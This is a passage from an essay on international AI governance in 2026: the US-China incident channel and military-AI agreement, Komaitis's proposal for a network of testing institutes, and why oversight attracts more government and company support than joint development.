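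The history of testing gives some reason to doubt that such promises will become binding soon. The UK government announced in November 2023 that leading countries and companies had agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after deployment. Almost three years later, the leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call were still asking for mandatory tests before deployment.

### Washington and Beijing

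The United States and China have started with talks. When Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI in general "superintelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean that it covers only systems far beyond human ability.

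On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, it was still not publicly known who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

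Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. A more general account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarised in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on guardrails, but that claim needs confirmation. It is also unclear whether officials held the formal dialogue session due by November.

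The agreement on military decisions, as Bessent described it, is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like other red lines on how AI is used, neither agreement would be easy to verify by counting chips.

The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". The United States was also restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes as a source of fresh friction. Under Belfield's agreement, China could regain access to chips by accepting verifiable rules. In November 2026 Washington was pursuing both the restrictions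 and the safety talks, apparently without offering to relax the restrictions in return for progress in the talks.

Talks can still lead to stronger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space less than two months later. Each could detect most of these tests from a distance, but they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A limit on AI training is more like a ban on underground tests, so an incident channel alone is unlikely to resolve disagreements over inspections.

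### A network in place of a single overseer

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes about internet governance, supports the Finnish-Norwegian demand for testing but doubts that states need a single new institution. He thinks the more urgent problem is that few public bodies can test a frontier model or challenge a company's claims about it. Governments then have to rely on evidence from the companies they regulate.

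Komaitis would build expertise in many countries and connect it. Researchers in Nairobi, for example, might notice a risk in a local language that evaluators in California would miss. Separate bodies write the internet's technical standards, distribute network addresses and coordinate domain names, with no single organisation in charge. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, incident-response teams appeared in different countries and industries, and in 1990 they formed a group to exchange information. For AI, Komaitis wants national and regional institutes to use comparable tests and share their methods and incident reports. Institutes that proved they could handle frontier models securely would get controlled access to them.

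This is a good plan for standards and testing, and much of it overlaps with the early phases of Belfield's agency, in which national institutes test models and share data. It would also survive one large country's withdrawal better than a single agency might. The institutes could test a model over the internet or inside the developer's facilities, so they would not need copies of it.

A network of institutes is less convincing as a way to verify a limit. Incident-response teams cooperate because almost everyone wants to stop a computer worm, whereas a government that has hidden a training run does not want anyone to find it. The institutes could agree on how to test a declared model and still have no right to enter the building where a state was training an undeclared one. The internet was also partly centralised, since the US government supervised the central directory of domain names until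 2016. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. This makes independent expertise more necessary, but it also means that a small inspectorate could cover much of frontier development if the United States and China let its inspectors in.

### Why oversight has more supporters

More governments have backed oversight than joint development. Regroup Playbook lists the proposals at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, including a convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore, global principles from Britain, and mandatory testing and incident reports from Germany and Singapore. None of the listed proposals is for a joint laboratory. Joint development seems to be ahead in funding, however, because EFAI's founders have lined up more than €1 billion, while the Finnish-Norwegian call has no budget.

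Governments also do not treat joint development and international oversight as alternatives. Germany and the European Commission signed the call, and the Centre for Future Generations describes them as founders of the Frontier AI Initiative, along with France, which was not on the call's launch list. But these European projects would not bring frontier development under shared control. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, made a similar distinction in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, where she said Europe's need for its own computing power had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI.

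Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Daily Jagran describes the aim as giving developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. The proposal would share the benefits of AI more widely, but open models would also spread capability and could not serve as a benefit reserved for members. Researchers have proposed more ambitious plans, such as the partnership of bridge powers, which Uppsala University (2026) was promoting again in August.

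Oversight leads largely because it is easy to support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of governments would accept binding inspections. If 80% of these governments and 60% of the others sign a non-binding call, only about 36% of the signatories would accept inspections, so a signature is weak evidence that a government would. Suppose instead that half of the willing governments invite foreign inspectors into one of their own data centres, but only 5% of the unwilling ones do. About 81% of the governments that invite inspectors would then accept binding inspections.

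The leading companies have another reason to prefer oversight: they would keep their models, staff and profits, while a merger would take away much of their independence. A single international standard could also reduce their costs. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report that finds differing national standards are already expensive. A single standard might be harder on smaller competitors, which have fewer people to deal with auditors. The leading companies' support is therefore weak evidence that oversight-first is safer, though it suggests they would resist this order less.

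Self-interest does not explain all the support for oversight. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists want an international body, and many of them have no frontier company to protect. Amodei's plan to coordinate the pace of development could cost Anthropic sales. Some of these people probably favour oversight because they think it would work, but in their letters and essays they do not compare it with a joint project that had the power to stop development elsewhere.

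Agreements that require little of their signatories might still lead to binding ones. Regroup Playbook offers the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model. When more than 50 countries met in Chicago in 1944, the United States wanted open competition between airlines and Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled that dispute, but they agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, and the organisation opened in 1947. National regulators still enforce its standards.

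An AI agency could similarly begin with incident reports and containment while governments negotiated chip exports elsewhere. It would have more trouble moving on to limits on development, because a cap on training would restrict what U.S. AI companies could make and sell, whereas sharing weather reports did not limit how many aircraft the country could build.
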